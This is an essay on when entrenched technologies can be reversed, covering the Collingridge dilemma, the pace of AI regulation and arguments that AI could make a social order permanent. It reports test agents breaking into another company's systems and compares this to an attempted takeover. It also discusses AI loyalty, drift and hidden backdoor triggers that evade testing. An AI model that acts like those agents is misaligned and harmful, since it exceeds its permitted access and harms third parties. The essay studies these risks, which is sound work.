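Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped petrol from igniting at the wrong moment in engines. Workers died making it in 1924, and several health experts warned against spreading lead through city streets, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. In the 1970s, car makers adopted catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the converters, so a powerful industry now needed unleaded petrol. Filling stations sold both kinds while the old cars wore out. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as the amount in petrol declined, which gave regulators strong evidence for further cuts. Removing lead from petrol could not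 undo the damage to people who had already grown up breathing it.

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe refrigerant. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses. At first the treaty required countries to cut CFCs by half. As firms developed substitutes, governments agreed to a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely achieved by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

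Monitoring helped enforce the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. When scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only in the 2060s.

Sweden had a different problem. Nobody was especially attached to driving on the left, but no driver could safely move to the right alone. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected the change, but parliament voted for it in 1963. At 4:50 in the morning on 3 September 1967, the few vehicles on the road stopped, crossed to the other side, and set off again at five. Most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right, and Sweden's neighbours drove on the right too.

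The United States tried to go metric with the Metric Conversion Act of 1975. The act left the change voluntary and set no deadline, so each firm could wait for its customers and suppliers to switch first, and most did. The effort probably also stalled because changing measures means replacing tools and retraining people across the economy.

### Stopping before a technology spreads

Biologists have twice tried to act before there was anything to reverse. In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that the bacterium's species lives in the human gut. In 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

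About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how recombinant DNA research should resume. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the research continued without the disasters people had feared.

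Asilomar shows that scientists can pause promising work, but the pause was short and most participants expected to start again. It is also hard to say whether their caution prevented an accident or there was never much danger. Conditions were unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and there was little industry to object. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many scientists work for companies. The pause also could not prevent secret work, and the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

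The second attempt concerns mirror life. The proteins of all known organisms consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The 38, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

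Scientists who warned about the threat from mirror bacteria thought one was at least a decade away. Scientists have since held international meetings on which research to limit, because mirror molecules on their own could make long-lasting drugs and don't pose the same threat. They find it harder to agree about intermediate steps, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. As of 2026 nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, and no treaty forbids one. The restraint is voluntary, but companies have given up little so far, because none sells anything that depends on a mirror cell.

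### The conditions for reversal

All these cases are famous, so we can't infer from them how often reversal succeeds. People forget the many technologies that gave way without a struggle. Liebowitz and Margolis list several, including the typewriter, which computers replaced. Technologies that researchers abandoned early leave few traces, and nobody can count the better designs that were never funded. The famous cases do refute the claim that entrenched technologies never change, and comparing them with failed reversals gives some idea of what helps.

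A good substitute probably helps most when a society tries to give up an entrenched technology. Countries replaced leaded petrol and CFCs without giving up cars or refrigerators. Fossil fuels have been harder to give up, partly because they have so many uses and no single substitute covers them all.

Reversal is also easier when few people have to agree, or when one authority can bind everyone else. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, whereas nearly every business and household burns fossil fuels or uses electricity made from them. Those who change must also have some protection against those who don't. Sweden's common date protected drivers, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules protected countries. Visible or measurable harm makes it easier to win support, and a lasting reversal usually needs at least one powerful group to gain from it, as car makers did from unleaded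 fuel.

AI meets some of these conditions. A handful of companies train the most capable systems, and they depend on very few firms for advanced chips. That gives governments a few places to intervene, as with CFCs. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall all the copies.

Whether AI has a safer substitute depends on what makes it dangerous. If the danger comes from one method of training, or from letting systems act without supervision, companies could change that feature and keep selling AI, much as refiners kept selling petrol after removing the lead. If it comes from the systems' general ability, a safer substitute would lack what customers are paying for. Some harms are also easier to see than others. Fraud and bad advice leave victims who can complain, but no test comparable to a blood test for lead can measure the chance that people will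 lose control of a system more capable than any yet built.

AI is weakest on protection for those who hold back. Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026, but no binding international agreement stops a rival from using the pause to get ahead. Restraint like the biologists' would also be difficult for AI as a whole, because it already has paying customers and large private investors. It would be easier for kinds of system that nobody has built yet, although companies that expect to profit from them already have a reason to object.

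## Why the evidence tends to come after the chance to act

The scientists who met at Asilomar had to decide about recombinant DNA before anyone had seen it cause harm. If they had waited for an accident, they would have known more about the danger, but by then an industry might have depended on the technique. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

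The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem (a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used) with a power problem (the technology is hard to change afterward). Solving one tends to make the other worse, because much of the information comes from use. Suppose a new drug seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of the people who take it. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including anyone who is harmed. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have been harmed and doctors may notice a pattern, but by then patients rely on the drug and a company has built factories to make it. A regulator who limits the drug to 3,000 patients avoids most of the harm but may never learn that the drug is dangerous.

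### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they can discover early and correct cheaply, rather than to try to forecast better. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people will always make mistakes, and that progress depends on finding them. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is at risk. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

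In a hypothetical example of this advice, a country expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. It can build one large power station for $3 billion, which takes ten years, or ten small ones for $360 million each, which take two years apiece. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $600 million more. But if the country turns out to need only 400 megawatts, it can stop after four small stations and spend $1.44 billion instead of $3 billion. Collingridge thought this kind of extra cost was often worth paying.

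He looked for inflexibility in long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build enough to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. Companies that build data centres because they fear running short of computing power could fall into the same pattern.

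Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might mean developing no new technologies at all. That seems too strong, since many new products are easy to withdraw. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to reverse it within days. Genus and Stirling raise the harder problem that small, correctable steps may be too slow for a danger like climate change. They add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain any influence over it.

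Trial and error also works only if people survive the error. Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that can't be taken in small steps, but he couldn't guarantee that anyone would recognise such a decision in time. He also thought it deeply misleading to add up probabilities where people are simply ignorant, so he would probably have rejected much of the expected-value reasoning now used to support early action on AI.

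### How much people know early

CFCs fit the dilemma well, because their makers had no reason to think about the ozone layer. With other technologies, somebody knew about the danger and the people in charge did little. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* gives antibiotic resistance as an example of an unexpected result. But Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little of it could breed resistant microbes.

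Institutions can also produce ignorance. Collingridge wrote about Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, who also advised the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge blamed unequal funding, the domination of a field by a few experts, and official secrecy for keeping such errors hidden. Independent research and open records would help in these cases without requiring anyone to predict the future.

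Historians look for the warnings that turned out to be right, which makes it easy to exaggerate how much people knew at the time. An official in 1898 had no reliable way to tell Deane's report from warnings that would prove unfounded. Still, these cases show that sometimes the information exists but no one is obliged to consider it.

Liebert and Schmidt argue that people can now judge some technologies before knowing their consequences, because researchers increasingly pursue science for practical purposes. Funders can ask what the work is for. That question works well for mirror bacteria, where the proposed organism is itself the danger. It would have helped much less with social media, whose effects on politics or teenagers were hard to predict from its founders' aim of connecting people.

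### Whether control is lost late

Refrigerators once had latches that a child trapped inside could not open. According to USC Dornsife, engineers replaced the latches only after a media outcry. A 1956 US law then required new refrigerators to open from the inside. Refrigerators were entrenched by then, but manufacturers could still change the latch at little cost. The old refrigerators remained dangerous until people got rid of them.

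Evidence that arrives late can even increase control over a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that controlling a risk requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Entrenchment makes intervention more expensive, but evidence of harm makes it easier to win support and helps engineers see what to change. Governments had more power over CFCs in 1987 than in 1974, although the industry was older, because they had better evidence and firms were closer to having substitutes.

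Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes his claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that any society that regained control acted early enough. They also find that he treats politicians as outsiders who steer technology, when researchers and engineers shape it from within. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that this is not a true dilemma. Both problems come in degrees, so there may be a middle period when people know enough to act and change is still practical. It is more accurate to treat the dilemma as a common tendency than as a law.

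The UCLA article also sorts past risks by how hard they were to manage. Risks from scientific research itself were among the easier ones, which fits the experience at Asilomar. The harder ones included risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and risks from broad, poorly defined technological capabilities. AI belongs in both of these harder groups.

### Irving's case for acting without the answers

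Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, thinks the evidence will not settle the most basic debates about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. In his view, humanity's survival depends on what AI systems can do, what motivates them and how people act. He says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

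Irving expects it to remain unclear whether companies can control a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for a podcast in June 2026, reports that Irving expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks the companies' plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will.

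If he is right about the phase shift, success with today's models is weak evidence that the same methods will work later. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence and see what it does. In the drug example, regulators learn from the first hundred victims and save everyone else, but a failed test of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to use the evidence.

Irving concludes that people must act despite the uncertainty and pause AI development now. He also warns against letting unresolved disputes take over urgent discussions. His argument shows that waiting for agreement could be a mistake, but open questions alone don't make the odds 50%. Someone could agree with him about every unresolved debate and still put the danger at 5%. Irving says he isn't claiming precision.

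Uncertainty also justifies some actions more easily than others. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the scientific panel of a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Research requires relatively little sacrifice, and people can stop it if the danger turns out to be small. A pause requires far more, so it needs a stronger argument than expert disagreement.

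Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, makes one such argument in lectures that appear in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when it matters most. His point concerns Collingridge's power problem, since a company that has never practised stopping, and governments that can't check whether it has stopped, may be unable to halt development in an emergency.

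Irving says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down if someone could persuade them all, though he thinks that would be hard. By contrast, millions of drivers and firms kept the petrol car in place. AI's power problem therefore currently has more to do with competition than with entrenchment. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge also recognised competition as an obstacle, because rivals trying to perfect one technology stop exploring alternatives.

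### The speed of AI and the speed of law

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, it reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, and says it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

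| Date | AI time horizon | European AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the act |
| August 2024 | | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | About 1 hour | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | About 5 hours | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
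| December 2027 | | The first postponed high-risk rules are due to apply |

The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law in force. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles every seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, it grows nearly 50-fold in that time, and recent growth has been faster. The Commission wrote its proposal nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, will start more than six and a half years after the proposal if the EU keeps to its new timetable.

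Other legislatures have moved faster. California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Legislatures can act within weeks after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But that speed depends on a disaster that everyone has seen, and Irving expects such evidence to come too late.

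The comparison between time horizons and laws is also loose. Danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the software tasks a model can do, and a well-written law doesn't need replacing with every new model. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the amount of computing that brings a model under its strictest rules without new legislation. Collingridge would probably have approved, since setting that threshold at the wrong level is a likely mistake and this makes it easy to correct.

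### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give societies time to notice problems and respond. They think the speed at which new models appear is a poor guide to how soon that will happen. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption takes much longer because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise production around them.

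They therefore favour resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage when something goes wrong and help people learn from it. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, partly because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their approach is much like Collingridge's, since both rely on many small decisions that people can correct.

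*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that regulation could slow the adoption of AI considerably, but probably not for decades. Regulation delayed even Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years. AI won't need government approval for some jobs, and success there could persuade regulators to allow it elsewhere. A five-year delay would be useful, but the European Union will have taken longer than that to apply its rules for high-risk AI.

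Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for harms that grow with adoption, such as lost jobs or dependence on AI for decisions. If companies take years to reorganise around AI, as factory owners did with electric motors, governments can learn from the first to do so and adjust before most people are affected.

An accident in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had adopted these agents, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to contain AI with ordinary security measures, such as giving each system only the access it needs, but those measures failed at one of the leading companies. OpenAI reported that it did not discover that its agents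 were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The accident also weakens Irving's claim that the answers will come too late, because it gave clear evidence of a danger while people could still act on it. OpenAI contained the agents, and investigators published what had happened. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. The time left to act after such a warning depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research, which Christiano expects within a year or two. As soon as the companies doing that research have trained a new model, they can use it to work on the next one, without waiting for customers to adopt anything.

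## Whether AI could make a social order permanent

Faster AI research would leave people less time to notice a mistake, but they could still correct most mistakes later, though with some loss. The case for early action also depends on whether some changes could become permanent, and permanence is very hard to achieve. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of collapse below about 7 in 10 million.

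Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to make a social order permanent. A dominant power would have to preserve a detailed statement of its aims, keep AI systems pursuing them, and stop anyone from disrupting those systems. They discuss only briefly whether any power would choose to do this.

### Preserving the aims

Founders have had trouble telling later generations what they wanted. The Bible's writers left no record of what they would have thought about modern technologies, and American judges still argue over what the drafters of the US Constitution meant. Finnveden and colleagues think a founding group could leave behind a mind as well as a text, such as a computer emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Officials with a new question could then start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill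 compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution.

Engineers can protect stored data by keeping several copies. Suppose an archive holds five, and each copy of a particular binary digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year. Every year a program compares the copies and restores the version that most of them share. It makes a mistake only if at least three copies have failed. There are ten ways for exactly three to fail, five ways for four and one way for all five, so the probability of a mistake is

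(10 × 0.01³ × 0.99²) + (5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99) + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 votes. At that rate the digit has an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years. Seven copies would raise this to two million years. A file of a billion digits would need only 21 copies for a better than even chance of lasting a million years without a single error.

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. A fire or a meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies would have to be kept in different parts of the world. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the information. This part of the argument is well supported, since it requires little more than standard engineering.

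### Keeping the AI systems loyal

Honduras's ban on presidential re-election failed because judges were willing to set it aside, even though its wording was intact. To make a social order permanent, a dominant power would therefore need enforcers whose aims stayed the same, as well as a way to preserve the wording of its rules.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will pursue the aims its developers intended, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would face an easier version of it than companies do. Human-level systems would be enough for its purposes, so it wouldn't have to control a superintelligence. It could ban rival systems and then use methods too slow or expensive for a company with competitors. The systems' aims could also differ slightly from the founders', as long as they stayed closer to them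 than future generations' aims would. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if companies keep building more capable systems without solving alignment. That outcome would also leave people little choice about the future.

A loyal AI system might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its job, and people's values often change as they learn. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones, or give several copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they reach the same decision. If AI systems matter morally, treating them this way might be seriously wrong, but an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

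Majority voting works less well for judgments than for stored digits. Five copies of an AI judge that each err independently in 1% of cases would reach a wrong verdict about once in 100,000 cases. But if some argument misled every copy in the same way once in 1,000 cases, the panel would be wrong at least that often, however many judges it had. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. An institution could respond to shared errors by keeping its systems away from the arguments that cause them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

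Testing has limits too. A disloyal system might behave well until someone showed it the factors of a certain enormous number. It could recognise them by multiplying them together, but testers couldn't reproduce the trigger because they wouldn't know the factors. The paper suggests supervising a system closely whenever it meets something so unfamiliar, and using tools to read its internal workings. It considers it more likely than not that a determined institution could build AI transparent enough for this.

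They call the arguments about storage and outside threats "solid" but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. It would also be very hard to confirm that the systems were loyal enough. Testers would need to observe about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's yearly failure rate was below 7 in 10 million. They could run a million copies for a little over four years, but that would be equivalent only if the copies failed independently and future conditions resembled those in the test.

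### Surviving disasters and enemies

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or 1 in a million a year. That risk alone would give a civilisation less than an even chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation of machines would be more resilient, partly because diseases wouldn't infect its members. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

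Human opponents are a bigger worry. The paper assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and examines whether it could keep that dominance. One extreme method is to assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford.

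The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. It might only have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. The authors are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do damage everywhere in a highly centralised world.

Dominance is a very large assumption because it removes most of the difficulties real governments face. The claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years.

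### Removing the old causes of change

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes fell when a leader died, when soldiers joined a coup, or when a new technology such as the printing press helped unwelcome ideas spread. MacAskill describes several ways advanced technology could remove these causes of collapse.

One way AI could make a social order permanent is by keeping the same rulers alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Advances in medicine might also let biological rulers live indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues report conflicting evidence about how much this would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological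 change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

Both could be right, because removing one danger achieves little while others remain. Suppose that each year a regime has a 2% chance of falling to a succession crisis, a 2% chance of falling to a coup and a 1% chance of falling to an invasion. It would last about 20 years on average. Removing the risk of succession crises would raise the average to about 33 years, and removing the risk of coups as well would raise it to about 100. To last a million years, a regime would have to remove almost every danger.

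Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, with preferences that people choose for them. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, having been designed to, so the dictator wouldn't need a secret police. A democracy might also end its own moral progress by designing its children to agree with their parents, if that progress depends on young people growing up with different views.

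People might even make their own values permanent. A religious zealot could alter his brain so that no evidence would shake his faith. Someone might also choose to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey him, which would protect the choice from later doubts. This would matter most if these people also held power for a very long time.

Other developments would make disruption from outside less likely. A society at technological maturity, having invented nearly everything it could, would face few upheavals from new inventions. Better forecasting would help its leaders avoid mistakes. If one group held most of the world's power, no foreign competitor would force it to change. MacAskill worries that a world dictator would probably be more sadistic and narcissistic than the average person, and would never have to listen to opposing arguments.

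Power could also stay divided but stop changing hands. This could happen under defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks star systems would probably be defence-dominant, because an attacker would have to cross many light-years in full view of the defender. Whoever settled them first might then keep them indefinitely. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes his essay, adds in a footnote that this wouldn't amount to lock-in on its own, because ideas could still spread and change people's minds.

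These mechanisms depend on technologies that don't exist yet, and some are much more speculative than others. AI soldiers and police seem the most important, because every ruler so far has needed many people to obey, any of whom could refuse.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. It could use ten years of secure power to gain twenty more, and then forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." The term is an analogy to the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added to their life expectancy faster than they aged.

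Whether the regime escapes depends on how quickly its chance of losing power falls. If it holds on with probability 0.9 in every term, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and is certain to fall eventually. If its chance of failure starts at 0.1 and halves each term, the chance of lasting for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

| Chance of losing power in each term | Still in power after ten terms | Never loses power |
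|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% at first, then a tenth lower each term | 51% | 36% |
| 10% at first, then half as high each term | 81% | 81% |
| 50% at first, then half as high each term | 29% | 29% |

Longer terms alone don't make a regime permanent. Suppose the terms last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, as in MacAskill's example, but the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in every term. Its yearly risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, yet it is still certain to lose power eventually. According to his footnote in *Better Futures*, a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk falls faster than that. But this regime still has a 17% chance of surviving 17 terms, or about 1.3 million years, which would be permanent enough for almost any practical purpose.

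A small danger that nobody can reduce would change the result. If the halving regime also faced a fixed 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each term, it would have a 50% chance of falling within about 490 terms and would certainly fall eventually.

The arithmetic shows that escape is possible, but not how fast the danger would fall. Rulers would learn how to keep power, but their opponents would learn too. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started such a process, since their values have survived in modified form for about 250 years and might shape the rules that AI systems enforce. But one long-lived constitution is weak evidence of falling danger, because a constitution whose yearly chance of collapse stayed constant at just under 0.3% would also have an even chance of lasting 250 years.

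If he is right, the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the means to hold power permanently. A government that used early AI to stay in office for ten years might look like many earlier authoritarian governments, and people might not realize until much later that it had begun a permanent social order.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Events this century would remove about a third of the variance if they raised the chance of the good outcome to 79% or lowered it to 21%. So even if he is right, much would still be undecided in 2100.

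The estimate is MacAskill's judgment, and he shows no calculation for it. It depends heavily on AGI arriving soon. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gives a greater than 1 in 3 chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years.

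On these figures, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 60% chance of then causing explosive growth, so the chance of both is 54%. If almost none of the variance is settled otherwise, events in those cases must settle about 60% of it on average for the overall figure to reach a third. The estimate therefore depends on AI being very decisive as well as likely.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why decisions might come so close together. They calculate that AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and they expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have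 been different and much riskier.

The same speed could lead rulers to entrench themselves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that leaders who wanted only to stay alive and in office through such rapid change might have to build institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had built systems to check AI and enforce agreements, extending their control by a few more centuries might take little extra effort.

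MacAskill also relies on the fact that rulers have often tried to fix their subjects' beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Other attempts failed quickly. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases are good evidence that powerful people want to control the future, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would let them succeed, which is the harder part of the argument.

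### Whether one power would end up in control

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortal AI would not necessarily make values permanent. He says that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and that software doesn't die but "consistently rots". Many immortal competitors could also coexist without any of them taking over. Hanson thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that might produce a single stable ruler is "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts this will happen.

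Hanson's examples show that a long life isn't enough to keep an institution from changing. But Finnveden and colleagues add resets, supervision and backup copies, which a city or a firm's staff can't have. A firm changes partly because new people replace the old ones, and an institution that could restart its original decision-makers would be much less likely to change. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every kind of drift, so Hanson's doubt is still partly justified.

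His argument about the single ruler is stronger. MacAskill answers that a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. Suppose one country is six months behind another. If capabilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, but if they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. The country behind might still steal the leader's technology or threaten it with nuclear weapons. MacAskill himself thinks nuclear weapons favour defence, because even a far more powerful country doesn't want to be attacked with them.

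He also argues that lock-in could happen without a single ruler. Each country might make its own constitution permanent, or two countries might agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty. For the treaty to work, the two countries would have to inspect each other's systems and confirm what they were built to do, which nobody can do reliably today.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, ran into the same difficulty. In 2021 he argued that this century could be the most important in history, then named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case and admitted that his discussion of it had been "pretty hand-wavy". He thought technology might remove death, natural disasters and loss of control within a society as causes of change, but military competition seemed much harder to remove. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied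 a detailed argument, but they assumed that one institution had already won the competition.

Karnofsky thought competition might still determine the future. If societies fought over resources for long enough, the hardest-working and most aggressive might take over the galaxy. Hanson likewise expects that competition could eventually make some values more common than others without anyone choosing them, which would be a kind of lock-in without a ruler.

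Karnofsky also considered a third future that stayed free and unpredictable. He suggested that this century would be unusually important even then, because it would have established that freedom. This seems unconvincing, because if a free society could still fall into lock-in a thousand years later, people at that time would have at least as much influence over what followed.

Hanson adds that any power on Earth will probably meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable order. But a billion-year lock-in would still last thousands of times longer than our species has existed.

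### Whether the effects wash out

Another objection is that the effects of present choices "wash out", or stop making any predictable difference after enough time. History seems to support this, since almost everything about societies has changed. People who hold this view often make an exception for extinction, which is permanent.

MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in one slot. The example shows that a long period of change can end. Whether ours will end depends on whether technology can remove the causes of change.

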